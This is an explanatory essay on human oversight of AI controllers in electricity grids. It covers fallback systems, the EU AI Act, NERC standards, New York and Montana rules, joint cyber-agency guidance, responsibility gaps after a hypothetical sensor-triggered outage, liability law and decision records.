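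A controller can also be wrong when its confidence is high. In 2003 a large error at least revealed that MISO's model was wrong. If a controller's model were wrong but consistent, nothing would cause its confidence to fall. Early warnings therefore help only in cases that the controller can detect as difficult, and operators have to discover the other problems themselves.

Warnings can also make oversight worse, because operators who come to expect them may pay even less attention when there is none. They would then be less likely to catch errors that occur without a warning. A utility would need to measure how often the controller failed without warning, as well as how often it gave false warnings.

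### An automatic fallback in place of a person

Some engineers would respond to these problems by no longer expecting a person to step in. When the central controller fails, a simpler automatic system takes over at once, and people come in later to repair and restart. Bainbridge agrees for failures that develop within seconds, arguing that the response must be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge concludes that the process should not be built.

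Relying on an automatic fallback is more honest than expecting an operator to prevent a blackout in 22 seconds, which gives the operator the kind of responsibility without control that Gaube and colleagues describe. A fallback isn't affected by boredom, and engineers can test it every night. But a fallback that hardly ever runs for real can develop defects that nobody notices, or fail from the same fault as the system it backs up, as FirstEnergy's standby server did. A simple fallback also can't interpret a situation that its designers never considered, which was the reason for wanting a person.

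The fallback can make the network easier to run until people understand what has happened, even if it doesn't solve the exceptional case. The two parallel lines in the earlier example can carry 2,000 megawatts with a remedial action scheme but only 1,400 without one. If the scheme's controller failed, a fallback could lower the flow to 1,400 by cutting output at the remote power stations by 600 megawatts and raising it by the same amount near the city. If power near the city costs €50 more per megawatt-hour, this costs €30,000 an hour. No customer loses supply, and the network can again survive the loss of either line without help from the controller.

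A grid can't be stopped while an operator takes over, but it can be moved to a state with wider safety margins. This requires spare generation in the right place, and the change may take 10 minutes or more, during which the network is exposed. The system that makes the change also has to run on separate computers and communication links, or it will fail with the controller. If these conditions are met, the operator takes over a network with wide margins and has half an hour to study it, about as long as the plant operators Bainbridge described allowed themselves before a shift.

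## What laws and regulators require of human oversight

A law can require an operator to approve each decision, or only require someone to supervise the system that makes them. A central controller that makes routine decisions alone would break the first kind of rule, but it could comply with the second as long as the utility kept people on shift.

The main binding rules in Europe and North America do not require an operator to approve each routine decision on a power network. The European Union's AI Act will require human supervision of some AI grid controllers from December 2027, and North American standards already require certified operators in transmission control rooms. New York and Montana have AI rules for utilities, but these require neither approval nor supervision. Cybersecurity agencies give the strongest official advice against leaving AI in control, but following it is voluntary.

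### When a grid controller is "high-risk" in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its human oversight rules only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk systems, including those intended as "safety components" in the supply of electricity. A controller is therefore not high-risk just because it works on a power network.

Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 changed the definition of a safety component. Under the official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The amendments exclude systems that serve only non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation and automation, unless their failure "would endanger health and safety".

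The purpose test depends largely on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. The preamble to the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), specifies that the purpose is the one "determined by the provider". A provider could describe its controller as a way to reduce congestion costs, and the controller would then have no safety function under this test. The failure test doesn't depend on the provider's description. A controller that can close breakers would probably meet it, because closing them could endanger repair crews.

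The table applies the failure test to four kinds of learned software. The classifications are likely readings of the text, but no regulator has confirmed them.

| Software | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of how much charge batteries hold | Not high-risk | An error mostly costs money, and operators can correct for it |
| Fault locator that tells a repair crew where to search | Probably not high-risk | An error delays the repair |
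| Fault locator that also opens and closes switches | Probably high-risk | An error can energise a line that people are touching |
| Central controller of a transmission network | Probably high-risk | An error can cause a blackout, which endangers people who depend on medical equipment |

A vendor could dispute the last row. The preamble to the 2024 Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect it directly but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". A fire alarm in a data centre fits this description, but a controller that runs the whole network may not, because the network would depend on it. On that reading, the rules would not cover the most consequential AI system on the grid.

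The reading is weak because the failure test is in the law's articles, which a preamble can help interpret but cannot override. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* that, under draft European Commission guidance, a system can be high-risk because of how it could realistically fail, whatever its stated purpose. But that passage covers regulated products such as machinery, not power networks.

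The EU AI Act does not apply to software that only follows rules written by people, so it does not cover conventional FLISR and remedial action schemes. A European utility can remove operators from those decisions without any new duty under the Act, even though a wrong switching command from such software does the same harm as one from a learned controller.

### What the Act asks of the provider and the user

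Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that "natural persons" can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
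- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state"

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority". Here the deployer would be the utility.

Neither article requires a person to approve an action before it happens. The Act does require this for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such requirement for electricity. A central controller could therefore make routine decisions in a closed loop while a person supervises and can intervene.

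An empty control room would be harder to justify, because somebody has to be able to oversee the controller while it runs. But the Act doesn't specify where that person must be, how quickly they must respond or how many controllers they may supervise. One supervisor on call for several regions might be adequate for restoring supply on distribution lines, but a transmission network can collapse within seconds, before someone on call could intervene.

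The stop button also suits a power network badly, because the network has to keep running after the controller halts. To meet Article 14's "safe state" wording, a provider would probably have to supply a fallback that keeps the network within its limits, the kind that makes a handover feasible. But if regulators accept a button that merely freezes the controller's last commands, the provider could comply without making the network any safer.

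A separate EU regulation from 2017 requires transmission companies to train and certify the employees in charge of real-time operation. It applies whether or not a company uses AI, so a company would have to train and certify these employees even if its AI controller fell outside the AI Act.

### Later dates and missing standards

None of these AI Act duties applies to grid controllers yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the duties for high-risk systems in Annex III were postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI embedded in regulated products were postponed to 2 August 2028.

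The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard published by the EU for this purpose is presumed to comply with the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, when the others were still in development. A utility that orders a controller today therefore has no official measure of how much oversight is enough.

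The 2024 Act also exempted high-risk systems already in service when the rules began to apply, unless their design changed significantly afterwards. Grid controllers need frequent retuning, and it is unclear how much retraining would count as a significant change. A utility wanting to avoid the oversight rules would have a reason to install its controller early and describe every later change as routine maintenance.

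### Who has to counter automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires the provider to enable the supervisor to remain aware of automation bias. They argue that this duty belongs elsewhere, or at least not with the provider alone, because the bias occurs at the organisation that uses the system, and research attributes it to personal, motivational and organisational factors as well as to the system's design.

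The provider decides whether the control-room screen shows one proposal or several, and how many clicks it takes to refuse a proposal. The utility decides how many proposals each operator must review, how long a shift lasts, how often operators practise manual control and whether managers complain when someone delays a restoration. A provider could display a warning about automation bias on every screen and still have no influence over the utility's decisions.

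A defender of the Act could reply that Article 26 requires supervisors to be competent and well supported, and that a utility whose supervisors accept everything can hardly claim that they are. The Act also sets a general AI literacy duty for both providers and users, but the 2026 amendments weakened it. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to "take measures to support" its development and need not guarantee any specific level.

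Laux and Ruschemeier also question whether the Act should target awareness of automation bias or regulate the risk itself. Someone can know about the bias and still accept a wrong proposal. They propose that the harmonised standards refer to current research on the bias.

They note that such a rule would be difficult to enforce, because a regulator would have to prove that the bias had occurred, and for many decisions nobody knows what the unbiased answer would have been. This is less of a problem on a power network than in an asylum case, because a simulator can often show afterwards that a switching plan would have overloaded a line, and a utility can test its operators with deliberately wrong proposals. Grid control may therefore be one of the few fields where regulators could set a limit on automation bias and check whether it is met.

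In an early opinion, the European Parliament warned that a human in the loop "is not feasible in all cases", and that people who rely on AI miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills. The second warning is close to Bainbridge's argument about operators who watch automation. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the preamble of the final Act leaves out this explicit account of the risk. Article 14 requires awareness of automation bias but does not require a utility to keep its operators in practice.

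### Certified operators in North America

NERC's mandatory reliability standards cover the people in the control room in more detail than the software. PER-003, the standard on operator credentials, requires transmission companies, the bodies that balance supply and demand, and reliability coordinators to fill their real-time positions for reliability-related tasks with people who hold a NERC certificate. Candidates earn the certificate by passing an examination and keep it through continuing education. NERC's glossary defines a system operator as "an individual at a Control Center", so a program cannot hold the post.

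On the ordinary reading, PER-003 rules out an unstaffed transmission control room, but it does not specify which decisions the certified operator must make. Automatic generation control already runs in a closed loop in control rooms that comply with the standard. A central AI controller could take over routine switching on the same basis, while certified operators monitor it and can intervene. A utility might argue that a task no longer needs a certified operator once no person performs it. The wording leaves some room for that argument because the standard regulates positions without specifying how much of the work must stay with them.

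TOP-001, the standard for transmission operations, requires the grid company to keep its area reliable through its own actions or by issuing operating instructions. Other companies must follow these instructions unless doing so would be unsafe, illegal or physically impossible. The grid company must also give its operators the authority to approve planned outages of its monitoring equipment.

NERC's glossary defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel. Read literally, a controller's message to another company's power station would not count as one, so the station would have no duty under this standard to obey it. The controller could command the grid company's own breakers, and contracts or market rules could oblige power stations to follow its signals, as they do for automatic generation control. But a person would still have to issue an emergency order to an unwilling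 company.

NERC called in a white paper for operators to have the final input on AI's actions, but a company could ignore the paper without breaking any rule because it is not a standard. NERC's standards apply mainly to equipment at 100,000 volts and above, so they don't cover most distribution networks, where utilities already automate power restoration. States regulate those networks.

### New York and Montana

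On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission decided to require utilities to report their use of AI twice a year. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) describes the decision as an audit of gas, water and electric utilities. Each utility must explain how it uses AI and whether the model is classical machine learning or generative AI, according to *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026). The first reports were due in 60 days, which would be mid-November.

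King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service as the uses that prompted the decision. These are very different from closed-loop control. The commission's concerns included privacy and false information generated by AI models. Dennis DiBari of the state's Department of Public Service described AI in critical infrastructure as a threat that did not exist a few years ago.

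A reporting duty allows a utility to run any controller, with or without operators, as long as the utility discloses it. The duty would still be useful, because a regulator cannot oversee a system it does not know about. But the type of model reveals little about how dangerous it is. A generative model that drafts letters to customers is far less dangerous than a small classical model that opens breakers. The commission would learn more by asking whether the software can send commands to equipment, whether a person approves them, and what takes over when it stops.

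Montana came closer to a rule about human control. Its Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed on 16 April 2025, mainly protects the private use of computers from government restrictions, but one section deals with AI that controls critical infrastructure. The bill's first version required the organisation using the AI to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time", according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025).

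Legislators removed this requirement. Under the section now in force, the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the organisation "shall develop a risk management policy after deploying the system". The policy must be reasonable and consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST. A plan written to meet federal requirements is also enough. The section sets no deadline and doesn't require anyone to approve the policy.

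Even this duty may not cover routine decisions. The definitions in the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) limit it to machine-learning systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term they don't define. They also exempt systems that "perform a narrow procedural task". A utility could describe reclosing a breaker as such a task, even though reclosing one can be dangerous.

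The first version would also have allowed a controller to run without operators. It required only a way to return control to humans, and a utility could have met it on paper with an off switch and a list of telephone numbers. The quoted requirement did not cover the training and practice that people on the list would have needed to remain able to run the network. It would at least have made the utility consider who would take over. The enacted version leaves that to the utility's policy, which the utility may write after the controller is already running.

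Montana may also have made it harder to adopt a stricter rule later. Under the Act, state and local restrictions on the lawful private use of computing must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The Act lists requiring infrastructure companies to develop a risk management policy as one such interest, but not requiring them to keep operators in the loop. A regulator that wanted to require this would therefore have to show that nothing less restrictive would protect the public.

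### The cyber agencies' guidance

In December 2025, government agencies from seven countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. The lead authors were CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies. Agencies from Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand also took part.

The guidance advises companies to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop". This is the clearest official statement against a closed-loop AI controller, although "limit" does not mean "prohibit". Elsewhere the guidance accepts that AI may sometimes change control logic directly, and for those cases it recommends using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human involvement. A controller could follow that advice by handling ordinary cases alone and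 stopping for approval near a limit. The agencies warn that when AI influences control directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

The agencies also say companies should have a fallback for every process that uses AI, either conventional automation or manual control, and decide beforehand how poor the AI's output must be before the fallback takes over. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information.

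The guidance's examples favour local automation over central control. Small, pre-trained models may run inside local controllers, where they can balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. In the examples, AI at the supervisory levels above warns operators, predicts maintenance needs and makes recommendations. The agencies also prefer designs in which data flow out of the control network to the AI and the AI has no permanent inbound access. This protects the equipment if an attacker takes over the AI. But a central controller needs a path for its commands, so a utility that followed this preference strictly could use central AI only for advice.

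CISA and ASD's ACSC state that the guidance does not "impose requirements" and that all actions under it are voluntary. It could still matter if regulators or insurers began to ask whether a utility had followed it.

Britain has so far relied on guidance. In 2025 its energy regulator, Ofgem, published advice on the ethical use of AI that supplements existing rules. China's grid dispatch regulations, which date from 1993, require control-room staff to pass an examination and hold a certificate before they work a shift. Like NERC's standard, these regulations require qualified staff in the control room but don't specify which decisions those staff must make.

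### Four conditions for effective oversight

A utility can comply with a rule on oversight and still have a supervisor who prevents nothing. Sterz and colleagues have argued that a person oversees an AI system effectively only if four conditions all hold. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, summarise them:

- **Causal power:** the person has the means to intervene.
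- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough to recognise a risk and reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the person is in command of their own actions, and not exhausted or drunk, for example.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person is motivated to do the job properly.

The table compares the rules with these conditions.

| Rule | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
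| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Override and stop functions | Understandable limits and output; competent supervisors | Awareness of automation bias | Not covered |
| NERC standards | Duty to act; authority over monitoring outages | Certificates; notice when the alarm system fails | Not covered by the certificate | Not covered |
| New York's reports | Not covered | Informs the regulator, not the operator | Not covered | Not covered |
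| Montana's Act | Left to the utility's policy | Left to the utility's policy | Left to the utility's policy | Left to the utility's policy |
| Cyber agencies' guidance (voluntary) | Fallback and points for intervention | Training, logs and other sensors | Warnings about alarm overload | Not covered |

The rules cover the means to intervene better than other parts of oversight, but they mostly address functions and authority. An override button gives a person causal power only if they have time to press it and a better action to take. None of these rules sets a minimum time for the supervisor to respond, although a regulator could calculate one from the limits of the power lines and the speed of the controller.

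The rules leave a similar gap in ensuring that operators know enough to oversee the AI. The AI Act requires output that a person can interpret, but even a clear explanation will mislead the operator if it is based on a faulty state estimate. Only the cyber agencies recommend training staff to check the AI against other sensors, and their advice is voluntary.

Certified operators have shown that they once knew enough and have kept up the required training, but certification can't establish that they are alert in the eleventh hour of a quiet night shift. Bainbridge noted that attention fades quickly when little changes on a display, so a rule meant to ensure self-control would limit how long anyone may supervise a controller without a break or another task.

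Motivation is the condition the rules neglect most, and the work itself may undermine it. Faas and colleagues asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution to the work and contact with colleagues. The study was about designing better screens and involved grading rather than grid control, but an operator with 200 proposals to review in a shift would face much the same choice between checking every proposal badly and checking only some of them.

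Regulators could require each utility to report how many deliberately wrong test proposals its supervisors caught in time. A supervisor who lacked time, knowledge, alertness or motivation would do badly on this test, so regulators would not have to judge the four conditions one by one. New York's commission could ask for the figure in its existing twice-yearly report.

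## Who answers when an unattended controller causes harm

Suppose that at 02:40 a sensor on a power line fails and reports a load of 190 megawatts. The line is carrying 90 and can carry 125. A central controller treats the reading as an overload and opens the breakers that supply a town of 20,000 customers. The utility has assigned no operator to such decisions. Its on-call supervisor, who is at home and covers three regions, gets an alert at 02:41 and logs in at 03:05. The screen shows the same false reading, so the supervisor sends a crew to check the line, and the town has no power until 05:40. By then a resident whose breathing machine ran out of battery is in hospital, several basements have flooded because their pumps stopped, and a bakery has lost a night's production.

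An inquiry later finds that maintenance staff had reported the sensor as unreliable in the spring, but the report never reached the team in charge of the controller. It also finds that the vendor had retrained the model a month before the outage, and that the new version gave less weight to readings from neighbouring lines.

When an unattended controller causes harm, people who ask who is accountable may want an explanation, someone to blame, compensation, or someone with a duty to prevent a repeat. The table shows which of these each party could offer.

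| Party | Explain what happened | Bear blame | Pay compensation | Prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How the retrained model weighs its readings | If its engineers never tested the update with faulty sensors | Possibly, if the software was defective | Correct the model for all its customers |
| Utility | The sensor's history, and why nobody was on shift | If managers ignored a known weakness | Possibly, but its terms of service limit this | Replace the sensor and require a second reading before any load cut |
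| Supervisor on call | Only what the screen showed from 03:05 | Not for the cut itself | Normally nothing; an employer pays for its staff's mistakes | Report that three regions are too many |
| Regulator | Order an inquiry and publish it | If it knew of the danger and did nothing | Rarely | Require the same checks at other utilities |

The party that pays for the harm or orders changes afterwards need not be the one to blame. An insurer can pay a bakery for its losses in an outage even if nobody deserves blame, and a regulator can order new checks even if it had no part in the outage. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) draw similar distinctions in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. They separate the explanations that people owe one another from those that public bodies owe citizens, and they treat compensation as one of the purposes of blame.

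### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when a learning machine does harm, there may be nobody who can justly take the blame. The argument has six steps:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among alternatives.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine specifies what the machine will do. The user answers for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer answers for one that doesn't.
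3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, so neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict its behaviour.
4. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so a particular error need not be anyone's mistake.
5. A supervisor can't make up for this if the machine has more information than the supervisor or works too fast.
6. Nobody therefore has enough control to deserve the blame.

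One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but could not have predicted this wait. Matthias also mentions the computer that controls a nuclear power plant. He thought society would not give up such machines, so moral practice and the law would have to deal with the responsibility gap.

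The third step is weaker for a grid controller than for the elevator. A utility can freeze the model between updates and test each version before using it, so someone has a chance to exercise control. The outage in the example also began with a failed sensor, and a controller that followed hand-written rules might have cut off the town too. Grid engineers know that sensors fail, even though nobody could have predicted the failure at 02:40.

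Matthias answered this kind of objection by arguing that a machine's error rate doesn't settle who is responsible for a particular error, because it can't guarantee that the error won't happen. He is right about the particular error, but people do blame a driver who sets off with worn brakes, even though the driver can't predict which corner will cause the crash. The managers who let a town's power depend on one sensor took a similar risk, if they knew about it.

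Maintenance staff reported the faulty sensor and assumed that somebody would act, but the team in charge of the controller never received the report. The vendor's engineers may have assumed that the utility's sensors were sound. Each group has some excuse, and the controller's ability to learn has little to do with this gap in responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies caused such gaps long before AI, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. AI adds more companies to the chain and makes the reasons for a decision harder to find. Sharma and Pursiainen raise the same concern about critical infrastructure, where autonomy blurs responsibility among designers, owners and the people who run the system.

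*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that a responsibility gap can be a relief when every option wrongs somebody, because leaving the choice to a machine spares a person the guilt. An emergency load cut can be such a choice, since it means deciding which town loses power so that the others keep it. The 02:40 outage involved no such choice, because nobody needed to be cut off.

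### Tracking and tracing

If blame requires control, one remedy is to design systems so that people keep control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two conditions for this. They started from the debate on autonomous weapons but meant the account to apply more widely. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because someone who only presses a button when a light goes on lacks the information or the options to control anything.

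The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. A utility lets its controller cut load to prevent an overload from destroying a line or starting a cascade. To track that reason, the controller must cut load when, and only when, there is such an overload. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the problem with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. Similarly, the controller in the example was tracking a sensor reading that usually matched the flow on the line but did not at 02:40.

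Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system need only be reliable enough for its purpose, so one such error doesn't show that the utility lacked control. Somebody has to decide how reliable is enough and whose reasons count. If the controller compares options only by the megawatts they cut, it leaves out the resident's need for a breathing machine, which the townspeople would probably consider a relevant reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave such disagreements open and note that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad goals.

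The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. They need not be present when the harm occurs. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving.

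So a controller can, in principle, be under meaningful human control even when the control room is empty. The town's case would probably still fail the tracing condition, because the vendor's engineers understood only the model and the maintenance staff understood only the sensor. If the manager who approved the update understood neither, the outcome could not be traced to anyone.

A utility could prevent this by requiring one named person to approve each update, and only after finding out what the controller would do if each important sensor failed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people who rely on such a system have a duty to check beforehand that it will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. The check is a lot of work on a large network. With 5,000 sensors, testing each failure alone would take 5,000 simulations, which a computer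 can do, but testing every pair would take about 12.5 million.

### Blame for the nearest person

The supervisor had no control over the cut but is the only person named in the night's records. An alert went out at 02:41, nobody logged in for 24 minutes, and power did not return for another two and a half hours. A supervisor's slow response is much easier to explain to the public than a retrained model that gave too little weight to the neighbouring lines.

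*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a pattern in well-known accidents and the press coverage of them, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of an Air France airliner in 2009. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. As EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers who work in industry, presents the comparison, the person in a highly automated system protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame. This may be accidental or intentional.

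Famous accidents can show that people get blamed for harm they had little chance of preventing, but not how often this happens. It seems likely wherever a utility has one person overseeing many controllers. If a utility met the EU AI Act's oversight duty by naming someone with little chance of preventing harm, that person would be the obvious one to blame.

*Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper on robots and other AI systems with bodies, recommends naming the responsible party in advance. Its model is the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, under which an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers for how an approved car drives itself. The Act also protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives in self-driving mode, though that person still has duties, such as taking over when the car gives proper notice.

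A similar rule for power networks would make the utility answer for every command the controller sends. The supervisor would answer only for what they did after they had received an alert and had a fair amount of time to act on it. Under this rule, the supervisor in the example might have to explain the 24 minutes before they logged in. The wait for the crew would be easy to defend, since restoring power to a line that really was overloaded could have made matters worse.

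### The company's duty

Some philosophers think there is no responsibility gap. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* lists Tigard, Königs, Himmelreich and List among those who have challenged or denied it. According to *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, one argument is that designers and users are responsible for a system, even though they neither understand nor control it, because they chose to deploy it.

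This reply is particularly strong for a utility, because its duty to run its network reliably does not depend on the tools it uses. If a relay cuts off a town by mistake, nobody thinks responsibility has passed to the relay. Matthias later moved partway toward this view, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

Holding the company responsible settles who must prevent a repeat and gives everyone else a party to claim against, though whether they receive compensation depends on the law. Even with a duty to explain the outage, the company can't do so without records. Its responsibility also doesn't establish who within the company, if anyone, deserves blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people have less reason to be careful if they can always avoid blame legitimately, and they call it "legal solutionism" to expect new liability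 rules to solve the whole problem. A large company may treat a fine as a cost of doing business.

### Penalties on the registered company

The US Congress made reliability standards mandatory in 2005, after the 2003 blackout. They bind the companies that NERC has registered as owners, operators or users of the high-voltage network. The maximum penalty is now more than $1.5 million a day for each violation. Eric Swidey, founder of a company that sells AI decision-making frameworks to regulated businesses, writes in a Utility Dive opinion article that penalties under the cybersecurity standards routinely reach seven figures.

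The standards hold the company responsible even when one employee's action triggers the event. In February 2008, a field engineer at Florida Power & Light disabled two levels of protection while investigating a faulty switch. A short circuit then spread into a blackout that cut 3,650 megawatts of load. The company said the engineer had acted without authorization, but in 2009 it agreed to pay $25 million to settle the regulators' case. Blaming its software would be unlikely to spare a company a penalty either.

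Still, the town's outage might not lead to any penalty. The regulator would have to find a requirement that the utility had broken, because an outage is not in itself a violation, and the standards don't cover most local lines. Unless the vendor runs part of the network, it isn't on the register and would pay only if its contract with the utility made it share the cost. None of the money would go to the resident, the householders or the bakery, because penalties are meant to deter violations, not to compensate victims.

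### Who pays the town

American utilities supply electricity under tariffs, which are terms of service that a state regulator approves. Tariffs commonly exclude or limit liability for outages caused by ordinary negligence, and leave customers a claim only for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. The usual justification is that one mistake can harm millions of people and unlimited claims would raise everyone's bills.

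Two cases from the New York City blackout of 1977 show the limits of a utility's liability. A grocery chain won compensation for spoiled food and lost business after a jury found the utility, Consolidated Edison, grossly negligent. But in 1985 the state's highest court rejected a claim by a tenant who had fallen on a dark staircase in his apartment building. The court held that the utility, despite its gross negligence, owed the tenant no duty there because his landlord had the contract for electricity on the stairs.

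In the example, the three claimants would therefore have to show that the utility was grossly negligent. The ignored report about the sensor would help them. The absence of an operator might help too, but if most utilities had automated such decisions and their regulators had accepted it, the utility could argue that it had followed normal practice. The utility may thus owe the town nothing, even though it holds the duty. The claimants could sue the vendor instead, but American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, and they generally don't allow product claims for purely financial losses such as the bakery's.

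The European Union has chosen a different rule for defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly covers software, whether it runs on a device or remotely. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

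That removes much of Matthias's difficulty over compensation, because a manufacturer can owe money for a defect it didn't predict. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer usually isn't liable for a defect that arose after the sale, unless the defect came from an update under its control. The vendor's retraining in the example would probably count as such an update. If the utility had substantially modified the model outside the vendor's control, the utility would count as the manufacturer.

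A manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence might protect the vendor of a controller that failed in a previously unknown way. It would be of little use in the town's case, since engineers have known for decades that one bad reading can mislead a control system.

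The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. The resident and the householders could claim from the vendor if the software was defective, and the vendor couldn't use a contract with the utility to exclude their claims. The bakery could not claim, because the directive doesn't cover lost production. Like the older directive, it also treats electricity as a product. Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2014 that a network company had to pay for household appliances damaged by excess voltage. That ruling probably wouldn't help after an outage, because the claim would need defective electricity and none was delivered.

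A controller that entered service in November 2026 remains under the old 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue users of AI for negligence, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw it. Claims against a European utility for running a controller carelessly therefore still depend on national law and the utility's terms of supply.

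*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* reports that many ethicists dislike the idea of a responsibility gap because it implies that victims have no moral right to compensation. The directive shows that the law can provide compensation without requiring blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that strict liability needs only a causal link, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and the ability to act otherwise. A prosecutor would therefore have a much harder case against anyone in the example than the resident would have against the vendor.

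### Records for an inquiry

All these claims depend on proof of what the controller did. Investigators of the 2003 blackout could fill gaps in the computer records by interviewing operators and reading telephone transcripts. An unattended controller has no operator to interview, so the utility has to record the evidence at the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain from the source data through the decision to the action and its effect.

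| Record | What it contains | What it could settle about the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Every reading the controller received, with its time and any warning about its quality | Whether other sensors contradicted the reading of 190 megawatts |
| Model version | The model's weights, software and settings, and who approved them | Whether the version before the update would have cut off the town |
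| Commands | Each command and the equipment's response | Whether the controller opened the breakers, or a relay did |
| Limits in force | Line limits and caps on load cuts at that minute | Whether a fixed limit should have blocked the command |
| Who could intervene | The duty roster, the alerts, and what the supervisor could view and operate | Whether anyone could have prevented or shortened the outage |

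With these records, engineers can replay the decision. They load the software version that was running at 02:40 and feed it the recorded inputs, and it should again issue the command to open the breakers. They then replace the reading of 190 with the true flow of 90. If the software no longer issues the command, the false reading was necessary for the cut. They can also run the previous version on the original inputs. If that version leaves the town connected, the update played a part too.

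Replay partly answers Matthias's objection that nobody can read what a neural network has learned, because engineers can use it to test causes without interpreting the weights. It works only if the same inputs always give the same command, so the utility also has to save anything the controller carries over from earlier steps and any random numbers it uses. The engineers also need the true flow from another meter to replace the failed meter's reading of 190.

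The controller's readings are easy to store. If it receives 10,000 readings every two seconds and each takes 16 bytes with its time stamp, a day's readings fill about 7 gigabytes and a year's about 2.5 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Old versions of the model are easier to lose. Swidey warns that a company may have retrained a model three times before an auditor examines one of its decisions, and that the weights behind the decision may no longer exist. Swidey also distrusts explanations that software generates after a decision, and recommends records that the system makes at the moment of the decision and that nobody can alter later.

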